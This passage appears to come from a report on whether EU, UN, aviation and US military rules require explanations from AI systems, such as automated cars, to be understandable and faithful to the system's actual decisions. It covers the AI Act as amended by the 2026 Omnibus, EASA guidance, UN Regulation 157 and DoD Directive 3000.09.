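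These articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 so that the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

Cars are largely exempt even then. They belong to Section B of Annex I, and under Article 2, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. Articles 13 and 14 are not among them, but they can still affect cars indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Aircraft are also in Section B, and according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the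 AI Act*, the 2026 regulation moved machinery there too.

Fully automated vehicles need type approval under separate technical specifications, which the European Union (2026) amended in March 2026 to add requirements for automated valet parking. These specifications are a better place than the AI Act for a manufacturer to start looking for a European rule about its car's captions.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Its preamble excludes AI systems that providers intend solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. A separate program that writes captions to reassure passengers would probably fall outside the definition. But if the manufacturer's safety case relied on the same captions to help an operator catch errors, the manufacturer would find it hard to argue that they had no safety function.

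### Aviation, UN and military rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closest to asking for faithfulness. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how an application produces its results. To be reliable, that information has to be at least roughly faithful. The paper distinguishes what pilots and other users need during operation from what engineers and investigators need before and afterwards, which suits the different amounts of time they have. The paper is guidance for applicants and is not legally binding.

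UN rules emphasise records and evidence. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to show the driver clearly whether the system is on, and to record events such as takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres. Each record includes the time and, where appropriate, a reason code from a fixed list. A code gives much less information than a sentence, but an engineer can check exactly what triggers it. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems, as drafted, requires manufacturers to present a safety case. Neither regulation requires a car to explain its ordinary driving decisions.

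The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, with an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It also calls for relevant personnel to be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. That provision covers how the system works in general, and the directive sets no test for the reason a system displays with a particular target. The directive relies on rigorous verification and realistic testing for confidence in the weapon's behaviour.

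| Rule or guidance | Must explanations be understandable? | Must they be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for overseers | Arguably implied |
| European aviation guidance | Yes | Largely, through "reliable" |
| UN rules on automated driving | Status displays only | No requirement for explanations of driving decisions |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for trained operators | Not explicitly, for single decisions |

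Technical standards could still add a faithfulness test to the AI Act. Companies that follow an official European standard are presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have since published one such standard, on quality management. The others are still in development. Unless one of them specifies an intervention test or a similar test, a provider could probably satisfy Article 13 with explanations that its customers understand but that have little to do with the system's decisions.
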